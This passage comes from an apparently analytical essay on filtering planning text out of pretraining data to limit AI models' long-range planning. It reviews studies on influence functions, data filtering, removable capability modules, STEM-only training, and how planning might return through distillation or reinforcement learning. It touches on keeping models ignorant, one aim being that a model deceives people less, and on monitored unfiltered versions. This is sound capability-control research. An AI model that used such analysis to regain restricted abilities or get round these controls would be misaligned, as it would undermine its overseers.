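The Llama experiment is encouraging for the proposal because it shows that the habits in a model's training text can affect how much it gains from practice, which is what a filter would try to exploit. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar result for fine-tuning on worked examples, which helped most when models had already seen reasoning data in pretraining. But the Llama result is discouraging in another way, because changing the outcome took less text than a hundred or so long books contain. Llama is also an odd stand-in for a filtered model, because it had few of the habits as a result of ordinary pretraining,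 not because anyone had filtered planning out of its corpus.

Countdown is also a poor proxy for long-range planning. A puzzle takes a few lines of arithmetic, and trial and error works well. After Llama learned all four habits from examples, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened subgoal setting and working backwards from the goal. The two weakened habits seem more important for a project that lasts months, where starting again takes a lot of time. Gandhi and colleagues expected different habits to help with different tasks.

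### Tracing reasoning back to training documents

If a model's reasoning came from a few documents, a filter could remove those. Laura Ruis and colleagues looked for the documents behind a model's answers using influence functions. The exact way to measure a document's influence is to delete it, train the model again, and see how much less likely the model is to give the same answer. No one can afford to do this for millions of documents, so an influence function estimates the result from the finished model:

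1. Calculate how training on the document a little more would push the model's weights.
2. Calculate which changes to the weights would make the answer more likely.
3. Compare the two, allowing for how strongly the rest of the training data holds the weights in place.

Written as a formula, the influence of a document *x* is

−∇*f*(θ)ᵀ **H**⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*, θ),

where θ stands for the weights, *f* is the log-probability of the answer and *L* is the model's error in predicting the document. The matrix **H** describes how sharply the total training error rises as the weights change. A positive result means that the document made the answer more likely.

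Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They calculated how much each document in a sample of five million from the pretraining data influenced the answers to 80 questions per model. Half the questions asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The others needed simple mathematical reasoning, such as working out (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line.

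For the smaller model, the answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55 percent of the time. For the larger model, which got more obscure questions, the figure was 30 percent. The answers to reasoning questions almost never appeared in the top 500, even when they were elsewhere in the sample. Instead, the influential documents included ones that showed how to solve that type of problem, often with different numbers. For questions about slopes, these included a JavaScript function and a multiple-choice exercise. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with the others.

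Individual documents also had less influence on reasoning than on facts, relative to how much information the answer contained. This is why people often take the study as evidence that reasoning draws a little on each of many documents. But in the larger model, the top-ranked documents accounted for a somewhat larger share of the total influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones, although the researchers thought this might be noise.

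A filter aimed at planning subjects would probably leave most of these documents alone. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with a lot of programming advice, appeared among the top documents for reasoning ten times as often as its share of the corpus would predict. Its users mostly discuss particular technical problems, so filtering by subject would not remove their answers, though filtering by form might.

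The sample covered only 2.5 billion tokens, so it may have missed rare documents with a large influence on reasoning. Ruis and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because the most influential documents were clearly relevant. The questions were also much easier than planning a project, and the shared influence was mostly limited to problems of the same type. For example, documents that helped with slopes did not generally help with arithmetic. The study therefore supports the idea that models learn procedures from scattered text, but not that they learn a single procedure for all problems.

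### What a model can learn from the remaining text

Influence functions estimate the effect of a small change to the training data. Removing a whole category of text is a large change, and a model may partly compensate by learning from the remaining data. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) measured how much models compensate when they get no training for one skill.

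Their main example was the rule in chess that a player in check must get the king out of danger. In one experiment, they left every move in the text but didn't train the model to predict moves made in check, much like the loss masking in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. In another, they trained models only on games without checks.

The training data for the second group of models contained no responses to a check. Among the legal replies to a check, these models ranked the player's actual move highest in 65 to 68 percent of games, compared with 68 to 71 percent for models with normal training. The second group had evidently learned most of what makes one legal reply better than another from ordinary play.

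The models trained on filtered data had learned less about which replies were legal. Marosi and Antal tested this with pairs of positions and two moves, one legal only in the first position and the other only in the second. A model that knew the rule should prefer the legal move both times. Models with 9.7 million parameters did so for 65 percent of pairs and models with 163 million for 78 percent, compared with 93 to 97 percent after normal training. Players avoid exposing their kings in ordinary games too, and the models had probably learned part of the rule from those games. The larger models learned more of it, which fits Carlsmith's worry that more sophisticated models are harder to keep ignorant.

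In the masking experiments, Marosi and Antal also varied how many of the in-check moves the model learned to predict. They found that a simple relation fitted the results. If *f* is the fraction of the training examples that remain, then at a given level of general chess ability

odds(*f*) = *f* × odds(1) + (1 − *f*) × odds(0).

Here odds(1) is the odds that a model trained on all the examples gives a legal reply, and odds(0) is the same odds for a model trained on none of them. The last term is what the model learns from the rest of the corpus.

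This relation lets us compare a perfect filter with one that misses 5 percent of the examples. For the better chess models, odds(0) was about 1.5 percent of odds(1). Suppose a normally trained model gives a legal reply 98 percent of the time, which is odds of 49 to 1. A perfect filter would lower the odds to about 0.7 to 1, or a legal reply 42 percent of the time. A filter that missed 5 percent of the examples would lower them to about 3.1 to 1, or 76 percent. The missed examples would account for most of the filtered model's remaining odds of giving a legal reply.

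In weaker models, odds(0) was about 13 percent of odds(1), so the rest of the corpus mattered more than the leaked examples. The gap between models trained with the examples and those trained without them grew as models improved. A skill like this therefore depends more on direct examples in more capable models, which favours filtering, but only if the filter catches nearly all of the examples.

The rest of the corpus revealed much less about some skills. When Marosi and Antal withheld training on how to close a ring in a text notation for molecules, the model gave the right symbol a probability of 0.0004 where a ring should close. They also found that the relation needed extra fitted values for most skills other than the chess rule and the capitals of countries. No one has measured where planning would fall. The chess rule is also easier to isolate than planning, since it applies to a single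 move and a program can find every example.

A planning filter would also leave a model with many facts it had never seen used in a plan. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, tested whether a model can use such facts. They invented a world of 64 entities linked by eight relations and trained very small models on every link separately, on chains of reasoning that used only some of the links, or on a mixture of the two. The models then had to follow chains that included links missing from the training chains. Models trained on the mixture did better than models trained on either alone.

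Learning to chain some facts therefore helped with facts that the model had only seen separately. A model trained on a filtered corpus could still learn from news reports how regulators behave and from software manuals how to order steps, and it might combine the two to plan a merger. That would require much broader generalization than the experiment did, since all the links in the experiment had the same simple form. Huang and colleagues also found that training on single facts helped more when the chains were longer. This suggests that removing knowledge about regulators could harm long plans more than short ones.

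### Planning ahead while writing

Models also seem to pick up some ability to look ahead just from predicting text. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completes rhyming couplets in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given a first line about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the model compared the person's hunger to "a starving rabbit". It had represented "rabbit" internally before it reached the end of the line. When the researchers altered this representation, the model changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

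Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that only this sort of intervention can show planning. They require a representation that causes the later word and also shapes what comes before it. Reading a future word from a model's internal state is not enough, because the state may contain information that the model never uses. In one test, a model has to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" rather than "a", it has to anticipate the word "accountant".

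Of the Qwen-3 models tested, only those with at least 14 billion parameters consistently got this right. The two smallest always chose "a". Even the larger models rarely planned far ahead in couplets.

Other studies differ on how common such planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of it in 23 open models, the smallest with a billion parameters. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found information about the coming rhyme at the line break in several large models. But when they replaced each model's internal state at that point with one from a different couplet, the rhyme changed substantially in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. The others kept using the last word of the first line, so they could find a rhyme without choosing one in advance.

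*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) includes an example of planning outside rhyme, in which a model writes a program to arrange digits into the largest possible number. A representation of "sort" was active before the model wrote the command to sort the digits. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model started on a different solution that didn't use sorting.

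All of this happens over a few words, far short of planning over months. In ordinary web text, Ma and Rui could not predict the word eight tokens ahead from a model's internal state any better than from word frequencies alone. In theory, models should look further. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) cites a proof that learning to predict one token at a time is, in principle, equivalent to learning to model whole sequences, and asks why models in practice so often begin a task badly. A filter for planning text would leave in couplets and short programs, which give a model practice in choosing early words to suit later ones.

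### Socially learned habits or a general procedure

How much a filter could achieve depends partly on what planning is. On one view, planning consists mostly of separate habits that people learn from one another. Someone who pays into a pension at 25 usually does so because a parent or an employer told them to, not because they have worked out what life will be like at 70. Nobody can learn this by trial and error, because the result arrives decades after the decision. Each society passes on habits that have worked, such as saving for retirement, getting a contract in writing or consulting allies before a vote.

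The other view is that planning is a general procedure of imagining the goal, working out what it requires, choosing a step, and revising the plan if the step fails. People can do this in situations where nobody has taught them a habit. Many kinds of text could teach it, including proofs, computer programs and Mina's search for a way to reach her kite.

The two views lead to different predictions. Here, a narrow filter defines planning text by subject, and a broad filter defines it by function.

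| View of planning | Narrow filter | Broad filter |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, socially learned habits | Large losses in the filtered subjects and little change elsewhere | Losses in every subject, largest where the filter caught the most examples |
| One general procedure | Small losses, mostly of knowledge about the filtered subjects | Little change while enough examples of any kind remain, then losses in every subject |

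If planning is a set of separate habits, text that the filter misses does limited harm. A missed recipe, for example, would not teach a model how to negotiate a lease. If planning is one procedure, every missed example could help with every task, so what matters is whether all the missed text adds up to the small amount a model needs. A developer who believes the second view should therefore expect little from a narrow filter and require a broad one to catch nearly all of the relevant text.

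Some evidence suggests that training on one kind of material helps with another. In *Don't Lose the Thread*, removing 241 worked mathematics problems from the fine-tuning data lowered a web-search agent's score from 41.6 to 39.9 percent. The problems involved no browsing or other tools, and most of the loss was on questions that needed several steps of deduction. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), a small amount of initial training on abstract tasks such as sorting helped a small model learn both ordinary language and code. *RLP* (2025) applies reinforcement learning during pretraining and reports better reasoning even when the training text was an ordinary web crawl.

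These results are limited evidence. A loss of 1.7 points is small enough that some of it could be chance, and neither of the other papers measured long-range planning. A model that learns language faster after practising sorting may have learned to handle sequences rather than to reach goals.

Other findings fit the view that habits are separate. The documents that influenced answers to slope questions mostly did not influence answers to arithmetic questions. Marosi and Antal also took one of the models that had never seen a check and trained it on replies to knight checks, which a player cannot block. The probability it gave to legal moves rose from 57 to 90 percent in new positions of this kind, but fell from 39 to 35 percent in positions where the only legal reply was to block. In the crafting game, a style of planning that was missing from the farming examples did not carry over from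 alchemy during later distillation.

Most of this evidence comes from small models, though, and larger ones may generalise more widely. The larger chess models inferred more of the missing rule, and the larger Qwen models anticipated words that the smaller ones did not. If this trend continues, the view that planning consists of separate habits could be fairly accurate for a small filtered model but inaccurate for a large one.

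A mixture of the two views seems most likely. In that case, a narrow filter could weaken a model's planning in subjects such as negotiation and politics without making it poor at planning in general. A broad filter might do more, but the crafting experiments suggest it could still leave enough long plans for a model to learn from.

Ordinary text may contain too few complete records of long projects to teach this kind of planning well, because most people write about their decisions only in part, and often afterwards. If so, models would learn long-range planning mainly from AI agent transcripts and from practice, and removing planning text from the web crawl would make little difference. A developer would then do better to keep agent transcripts out of mid-training than to search trillions of tokens for strategy books.

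## What the model would lose

A filter that weakened planning would also remove text that teaches a model other things. The developer would have a smaller corpus, a model that is worse at related tasks, and a product that customers might value less. The size of each loss depends on how broadly the developer defines planning text.

### Less text to learn from

A model's loss, or prediction error, is the average of −ln *p* over all positions in a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Loss is measured in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms. At a loss of 2 nats, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 13.5 percent, since *e*^−2 ≈ 0.135.

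In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that predicts loss from a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. It is usually called the Chinchilla formula, after one of their models. The part that depends on the number of training tokens, *D*, is

410.7 / *D*^0.28.

This comes to 0.094 nats for 10 trillion tokens and 0.114 for 5 trillion. Halving the corpus raises the loss by about 0.02 nats, which would lower the probability the model typically assigns to the correct next token from 13.5 percent to 13.3 percent. The table applies the formula to a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, using the highest estimate for each definition of planning text.

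| Definition | Share removed | Extra loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 5% | 0.001 |
| Form | 11% | 0.003 |
| Function, qualifying passages only | 30% | 0.010 |
| Function, whole pages | 60% | 0.028 |

These numbers are only illustrative. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models on up to about 500 billion tokens, so applying their formula to 10 trillion extrapolates well beyond their data.

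Even an increase of 0.02 nats would be expensive to make up for. The formula also has a term for model size, 406.4 / *N*^0.34, where *N* is the number of parameters. According to that term, a developer who had halved the corpus would need about 158 billion parameters to match a 70-billion-parameter model trained on all of it. Training would take only about 13 percent more compute, because the larger model would process half as much text, but running it would cost more than twice as much for as long as people used it.

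The formula also assumes that the remaining text is a random half of the original. But a planning filter would leave some kinds of text, such as product pages and legal notices, almost untouched, and the model would predict those about as well as before. Its predictions would get worse mostly on planning text. If an average increase of 0.02 nats fell entirely on one token in fifty, the loss on those tokens would rise by 1 nat, and the model would give the right token 37 percent as much probability as before.

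Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found this kind of concentration in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. When they disabled the part of a model that specialised in one subject, the extra loss fell mostly on a few words specific to that subject. In the story of Mina and her kite, the equivalent might be the words that say where she puts the ladder. The average loss over all text would barely change, because most words don't depend on anyone's plan.

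### Damage to related abilities

The more text a filter removes, the worse the model becomes at neighbouring subjects. Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters on corpora from which they had removed 3 to 50 percent of the tokens. They compared each model's loss on medical papers, which they wanted to be high, with its loss on biology papers, which they wanted to keep low. Stricter filters made the models worse at both. For the same increase in loss on medical papers, token filtering consistently raised loss on biology papers less than document filtering.

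In that experiment, biology was the obvious subject to check for damage from the filtering. Planning is related to almost every subject, so a developer could test the wrong ones and conclude that the filtering had done no damage.

Experiments that remove whole domains give some idea of how far the damage from filtering spreads. Roland and colleagues trained small models on two million synthetic children's stories sorted into 48 topics, withholding some topics. They scored each model by its compute ratio, which is roughly the inverse of the compute slowdown in the medical experiments. A ratio of 1 means filtering did no harm, and a ratio of 0.5 means an unfiltered model needs only half its training to predict the text as well as the filtered model does.

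One of the withheld topics was "A Deadline or Time Limit", which is among the closest topics to planning in children's stories. A model trained without those stories had a compute ratio of 0.65 on them, compared with about 0.96 on the 44 topics that every model trained on. The model had therefore learned a good deal about deadline stories from other stories, and removing them did little harm on other topics. However, the 0.65 measures only how well the model predicts deadline stories, which is much easier than meeting a deadline.

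Roland and colleagues also withheld virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp from models with 800 million parameters. The filtered models had an average compute ratio of 0.99 on everything else. Such a small loss is expected, because each subject had only about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general material. Filtering out planning text by subject might cause a similarly small loss, but we can't infer from this experiment what would happen if a filter removed a third of the corpus.

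*MobileLLM-R1* found that general web text acts as "glue". This gives more reason to worry about a broad filter, because that text also contains most of the embedded planning.

No one has measured which abilities a planning filter would damage. The table gives a rough forecast based on the text that each ability shares with planning.

| Ability | Text shared with planning | Filter by subject | Filter by function |
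|---|---|---|---|
| Giving advice | Guides and forums where people work out what to do next | Large loss on work, money and negotiation | Large loss on most subjects |
| Following stories | Fiction, memoirs and news in which people act for a reason | Small loss | Large loss |
| Debugging | Issue threads and repair forums | Almost none | Large loss |
| Mathematics | Proofs and worked solutions | Almost none | Depends on whether labellers count proofs |

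Filtering would put the model's ability to give advice most at risk, because giving advice means planning on someone else's behalf. Suppose a nurse asks whether to leave a secure job for a training course. A useful answer depends on how long the course lasts, what the nurse will live on and what jobs will be available afterwards. A model trained on the filtered text could keep all of its medical knowledge and still answer this question badly.

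The model's story comprehension and debugging would suffer mainly if the filter were broad. A reader who can't infer goals won't understand why Willa, who is hungry, takes out a restaurant guide. A programmer looking for a fault has to choose a test that will rule out an explanation, then use the result to choose the next test. When Moonshot filtered out hacking, its model kept its coding skills but also most of its hacking ability. A planning filter that preserved debugging could likewise leave much of the planning ability in place.

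Filtering could also make a model harder to control. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Models trained with medical tokens removed refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without noticeably refusing more ordinary requests. But in a separate test, small token-filtered models were much worse than unfiltered ones at telling neurology papers from infectious disease papers.

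A planning filter might cause a similar problem. A developer may want a model to help organise a wedding but refuse to help organise a coup. The model would have to distinguish between the two kinds of planning, which may be difficult if its training text contained little planning of any kind.

### Long tasks as a product

Developers now advertise their models' ability to complete long tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as a model for "your hardest projects" and reports that it scored 6.2 percentage points higher than the previous Astra on an internal test of long workflows from consulting, finance and design. Even a filter by subject would remove text relevant to those fields.

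METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model is predicted to complete about half the time. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that time horizons rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of METR's hardest tasks.

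METR has since updated its measurements in a November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, a filter that cut a model's horizon from 40 hours to 5 would set its developer back three doublings, or about 11 months.

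Whether a filter would limit long-horizon planning depends on what makes a task long. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems is not a thousand-hour task, because many people could share the work. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Removing books on strategy would probably have little effect on a model's ability to do such work. Removing bug threads and other records of trial and error might have a large effect, but that filter is also the most likely to damage the product.

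OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives some indication of how much the company's researchers value coding agents. It reports that the median researcher's use in October 2026 would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices. In separate questions, the company also asked researchers how much of their team's compute and how much of its staff they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answers were 30 percent of the compute and 40 percent of the staff. These answers cover everything the agents do, including short tasks, so the value of long-range planning alone must be lower.

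Models are also much less reliable in everyday work than their time horizons suggest. OpenAI estimates that its agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after an adjustment in OpenAI's favour for unclear or impossible requests.

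Further evidence comes from *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that none met the standard the group expects of an employee. A planning filter would therefore remove less useful capability today than the advertised horizons imply, but the loss would grow as models became more reliable.

### Useful work that needs little planning

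Short-horizon systems might be enough for much of what people want from AI, as Barak and Edelman argued. Recent data on how researchers use agents is consistent with this. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), agents at OpenAI took on more implementation and experiments between January and August, but still rarely did high-level planning.

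This may be because agents are bad at it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that they still struggle to plan experiments. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A developer would lose little now by removing an ability that models barely have, but would also lose any later improvement in it.

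Carlsmith extends the argument to safety research. An AI system could write papers under supervision over fairly short periods, run brief experiments, look for bugs in code and test security, and none of this seems to require long-term goals. People would still have to think about the distant effects of its work. Carlsmith expects that the period when this research matters most may be worryingly short anyway.

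Carlsmith also gives reasons why this might not be enough. Some safety tasks may be so hard that people can't check the results. Developers may not be able to build systems that care only about the short term, or someone may easily turn such a system into one with long-term goals. A rival who trains a system directly on long-term goals may also get better results.

However, this argument supports systems with short-term goals, whereas a planning filter is meant to limit a system's ability to plan. The AI in Carlsmith's billion-dollar example is useful because it can think of good steps that the person can recognise but couldn't come up with. A filtered model might be no better than the person at thinking of such steps, in which case it couldn't provide the help that makes this arrangement attractive.

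Poor foresight could also make a model less safe in ordinary use. Carlsmith points out that when developers train a model to be harmless, they want it to be harmless over the long run. They want it to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. That request is easy to recognize as dangerous. A model with little grasp of delayed consequences might do worse when the danger is less obvious, such as when someone asks for a cheaper way to store chemicals that will leak into the groundwater decades later.

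### Token filtering and separate versions

Removing only the flagged passages, rather than whole pages, would preserve more text. If planning text is defined by function, this reduces the estimated extra loss from 0.012–0.028 nats to 0.003–0.010 nats. But a developer who couldn't tell which words express the plan might remove too few and leave much of the planning in place.

Another option, which Rathi and Radford suggest, is to give the public a filtered model and give approved users a version with all its abilities. The developer could make the second version by training the filtered model further on the removed text, instead of starting from scratch. Rathi and Radford think this would be reasonably cheap for a developer but still expensive for an attacker.

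Limiting an unfiltered model to approved users works better for weapons knowledge than for planning. Very few people need to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous, and the main risk is that a person will misuse the knowledge. A large share of paying customers want help with long tasks, so many users would have to be approved. Planning also raises concerns about what the model itself might do, which vetting its users doesn't address. An unfiltered version running inside the developer's own company might have the most opportunity to cause harm.

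### Putting planning in a removable module

Roland and colleagues developed a way to get several versions from one training run. They call it gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. A language model consists of many layers, and most layers include a block of weights called an MLP that processes each token separately. GRAM adds a few much smaller blocks, or modules, beside each of these core blocks, with one module for each restricted subject. The output of the combined layer is

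core(*h*) + *m*₁ · module₁(*h*) + *m*₂ · module₂(*h*) + …,

where *h* is the layer's input and each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Training then works as follows:

1. When the text is about a restricted subject, such as virology, the core and the virology module are both on. Training always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time. In the main experiment, it did so for half of the batches.
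2. When the text is general, training updates the core. A randomly chosen module is sometimes on as well, so that the core learns to work with or without it.
3. After training, the developer switches off the modules for subjects that a given user shouldn't have access to.

In the experiment with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, switching off GRAM's modules gave results close to those of separately filtered models. Training five filtered models took five times as much compute as training the single GRAM model. GRAM's results were also close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Users could turn on several modules at once without losing performance, so four modules would be enough for 16 combinations of abilities.

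The most encouraging result for planning is that GRAM tolerates missing labels better than filtering does. Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment with labels on only half of the training data. An ordinary filter treats unlabeled text as harmless, so the model learns from all of it. GRAM instead turns on every module for unlabeled text. The filtered models had a compute ratio of 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to lack, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. A likely explanation is that a module that has begun to specialise also absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabeled text.

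This could help a developer whose planning classifier misses a lot of text. But if the classifier recognised manuals and missed fiction, the module would specialise in manuals, and stories like Mina's might be too different for it to absorb, in which case the core would learn planning from them.

The amount of planning text is another difficulty. Each restricted subject in the experiment was about 0.25% as large as the general text, while planning text, if defined by function, might make up 10% or more of a corpus. A module large enough for that much material could also hold a lot of general reasoning. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to separate abilities that overlap heavily. They also judged their models by loss and did not test how later training stages, such as reinforcement learning, would affect the modules.

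A separate planning module would be more practical than a filter for a developer who wants to keep selling a model that can do long tasks. The developer could leave the module off by default and turn it on for work that it monitors closely. It could also delete the module before releasing the model's weights to the public. It is not yet known whether the rest of the model would plan poorly without the module. That probably depends on how much of planning consists of knowledge about particular fields.

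### Training only on science and mathematics

In 2020, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a more drastic approach called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools that inspect its internal workings to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else. He wanted to keep the model from learning how people think, because without that knowledge it should be less able to deceive them.

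With STEM AI, the developer chooses what to include and so avoids the hardest part of building a filter, which is finding everything that should be left out. A curated collection of proofs and physics problems would contain very little about negotiation, elections or office politics, so the model would lack much of the knowledge needed to plan around other people.

Under the STEM AI proposal, a model would still learn many general planning habits from proofs and engineering problems. If planning is mostly a general procedure, the model would keep much of that ability. But it might be able to schedule many experiments without knowing how to persuade people to fund them.

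The proposal would also discard a great deal of text. If only 5 percent of a 10-trillion-token corpus were suitable, the Chinchilla formula would predict an increase in loss of about 0.12 nats, six times the increase from halving the corpus. The formula wasn't designed for such a specialised corpus, so this estimate is rough. Developers could replace some of the lost text with problems written by other models, but they would have to make sure those problems didn't reintroduce accounts of human affairs.

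A model trained only on science and mathematics could not do much of the legal, financial and consulting work that developers now advertise, and it might struggle to understand requests in everyday language. It could be more useful for safety research, because finding bugs and studying the internal workings of neural networks are largely technical tasks. But Carlsmith's list of useful safety work also includes helping people coordinate, and the model would be poorly suited to that.

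## Whether planning would come back

After pretraining a model on filtered text, developers show it worked examples, reward it for completing tasks, and connect it to documents and software. Any of these steps could lead to recovery, the return of an ability that the filter had removed. A developer who relies on short episodes needs to know which of these causes of recovery the short episodes prevent, and which the developer would probably introduce anyway.

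No one appears to have published a test of whether a model can regain planning ability after planning was filtered out of its pretraining text. The evidence comes from small models whose training left them bad at planning, and from models trained on data with medicine, biology or viral proteins filtered out.

### Rewards and imitation

The closest experiment is in the second part of *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*. Men and colleagues further trained three small models on up to 3,000 alchemy tasks. The models had already learned the crafting game from different mixtures of plans. One had seen four styles of good plan in pretraining. The other two had seen those four styles plus four or eight styles of hasty, badly chosen moves.

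One of their methods was reinforcement learning with a reward for the outcome. The model attempts each task several times, and an attempt scores 1 if it produces the target item and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes every token in the above-average attempts more likely and every token in the below-average ones less likely.

Long tasks make this difficult because it is hard to work out which actions caused a success or failure, which is known as the credit assignment problem. A successful attempt with 15 steps may include four pointless ones, and the reward reinforces those too. If the model never succeeds, every attempt scores 0, no attempt is better than average, and the model learns nothing. The model that had seen mostly poor plans was in about this position before the extra training. It failed all 480 long test tasks, with eight attempts at each.

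The other method was distillation, in which a model (the student) learns to imitate another model (the teacher). The student attempts a task, and the teacher gives its own probabilities for each token the student could write next. If *p*(*v*) is the student's probability for token *v* and *q*(*v*) is the teacher's, training reduces

Σ *p*(*v*) ln(*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)),

which is zero when the two agree. Suppose the student gives a hasty move a probability of 90 percent and the teacher gives it 1 percent, with the rest going to one better move. The sum is then about 3.8. The student gets this correction at the move itself, whether or not the attempt later succeeds.

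The table shows the average success rate over short, middle and long tasks, in percent.

| Plans in pretraining | Before | Rewards on short tasks | Rewards on long tasks | Distillation on short tasks | Distillation on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good styles only | 79.3 | 79.4 | 79.2 | 77.6 | 78.2 |
| Four good styles, four poor | 26.1 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 42.7 | 41.3 |
| Four good styles, eight poor | 15.2 | 22.6 | 13.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 |

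Training with rewards on long tasks did not improve the model that had seen mostly poor plans, while distillation more than doubled its average score. But most of that improvement was on shorter tasks. After distillation on long tasks, the model completed only 5.3 percent of them, while the model that had seen only good plans completed 57.8 percent after the same training.

Rewards on short tasks raised this model's average to 22.6 percent, but almost all of that gain also came on short and middle-length tasks. By contrast, after rewards for tasks of five steps or fewer, the model with an equal mixture solved 18 percent of long tasks at least once in eight attempts, up from 6 percent. Training on short tasks can evidently strengthen long-range planning if pretraining has supplied enough good plans, so a developer who keeps episodes short still needs the filter to work.

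These models all differ somewhat from a filtered one, because even the worst mixture included good plans of every length. Men and colleagues argue that later training mostly picks out good habits a model already has. A model trained on almost no long plans would have less to pick out. But a real filter would leave many good plans in the corpus, and these mixtures show what later training can do when good plans are mixed in with bad ones.

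Developers are also finding better ways to assign credit. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) reward partial progress on each segment of a task, using one reference solution per task. On extremely hard mathematics problems, training with outcome rewards made no progress, but training with segment rewards did. Even if a developer treated each segment as a separate short episode, the model would still be learning parts of a long solution. Because someone has to supply the reference solution, this is another way for a long plan to enter training after the filter has run.

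### What a teacher can pass on

Whether distillation restores planning depends on the teacher. In the crafting experiments, the teachers solved every alchemy task. A developer with a filtered model would need a similarly capable teacher, such as an unfiltered version of the same model or another company's product.

Many developers already use distillation late in training. Men and colleagues list four recent models made this way, including DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5. The teachers for these models were specialised or earlier versions of the same model. If all the teachers came from the same filtered corpus and had trained only on short episodes, they would have little long-range planning to pass on. An outside teacher could pass on much more, even through short tasks. For the model with mostly poor plans, distillation on short tasks raised success on long tasks to 4.6 percent, almost as much as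 distillation on long tasks did.

Distillation seems to pass on planning patterns more easily than planning knowledge. Distilling the equal-mixture model on alchemy tasks from a teacher that used the same recipes raised the model's success on middle-length tasks from 13 to 42 percent. With an equally successful teacher that used different recipes for the same items, the model's success fell to 6 percent, because the training damaged its knowledge of the old recipes without properly teaching it the new ones. The researchers think such knowledge is easier to teach by training directly on worked examples.

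A model that had lost its knowledge of how regulators behave might therefore not regain it from a teacher in this way. But it could regain general habits, such as working backwards from a goal, which could carry over to other subjects. In a related experiment, distillation on alchemy alone raised success on middle-length farming tasks from 35 to 53 percent.

### Practice on single steps and on chains

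A developer might hope to avoid all this by making episodes extremely short. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether practice on single steps helps a model with longer tasks. The tasks were operations on simple data structures. In a single-step task, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 in the list [1, 2, 3]. In a chained task, it would have to make several insertions and deletions in a row and would earn a reward only for the correct final list.

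Each model practised either single steps or chains of 5 to 10 steps, with the same number of training updates. The researchers tested it on chains of up to 30 steps. Practice on single steps made models better at single steps but barely helped with chains, and it gave little or no gain on chains that mixed insertions with deletions. Practice on chains improved performance on both single steps and chains, including chains longer than any in training. The pattern was similar in three models from different families, and in a small trial where models had to call software tools.

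Part of the reason is that errors accumulate, so a model that makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps completes only about 74 percent of 30-step chains. A chain can also create situations that rarely come up in single-step practice. The researchers express both problems in one bound:

probability of failing the chain ≤ *C* × ε.

Here ε is the error rate on single steps, measured over the mix of steps covered in practice. *C* is at least the number of steps in the chain, and it grows if the chain leads to situations that were rare in practice. With 30 steps and an error rate of 1 percent, the bound is 30 percent if practice covered everything evenly. If practice underrepresented some situations tenfold, *C* would be 300 and the bound would be 300 percent, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 100 percent.

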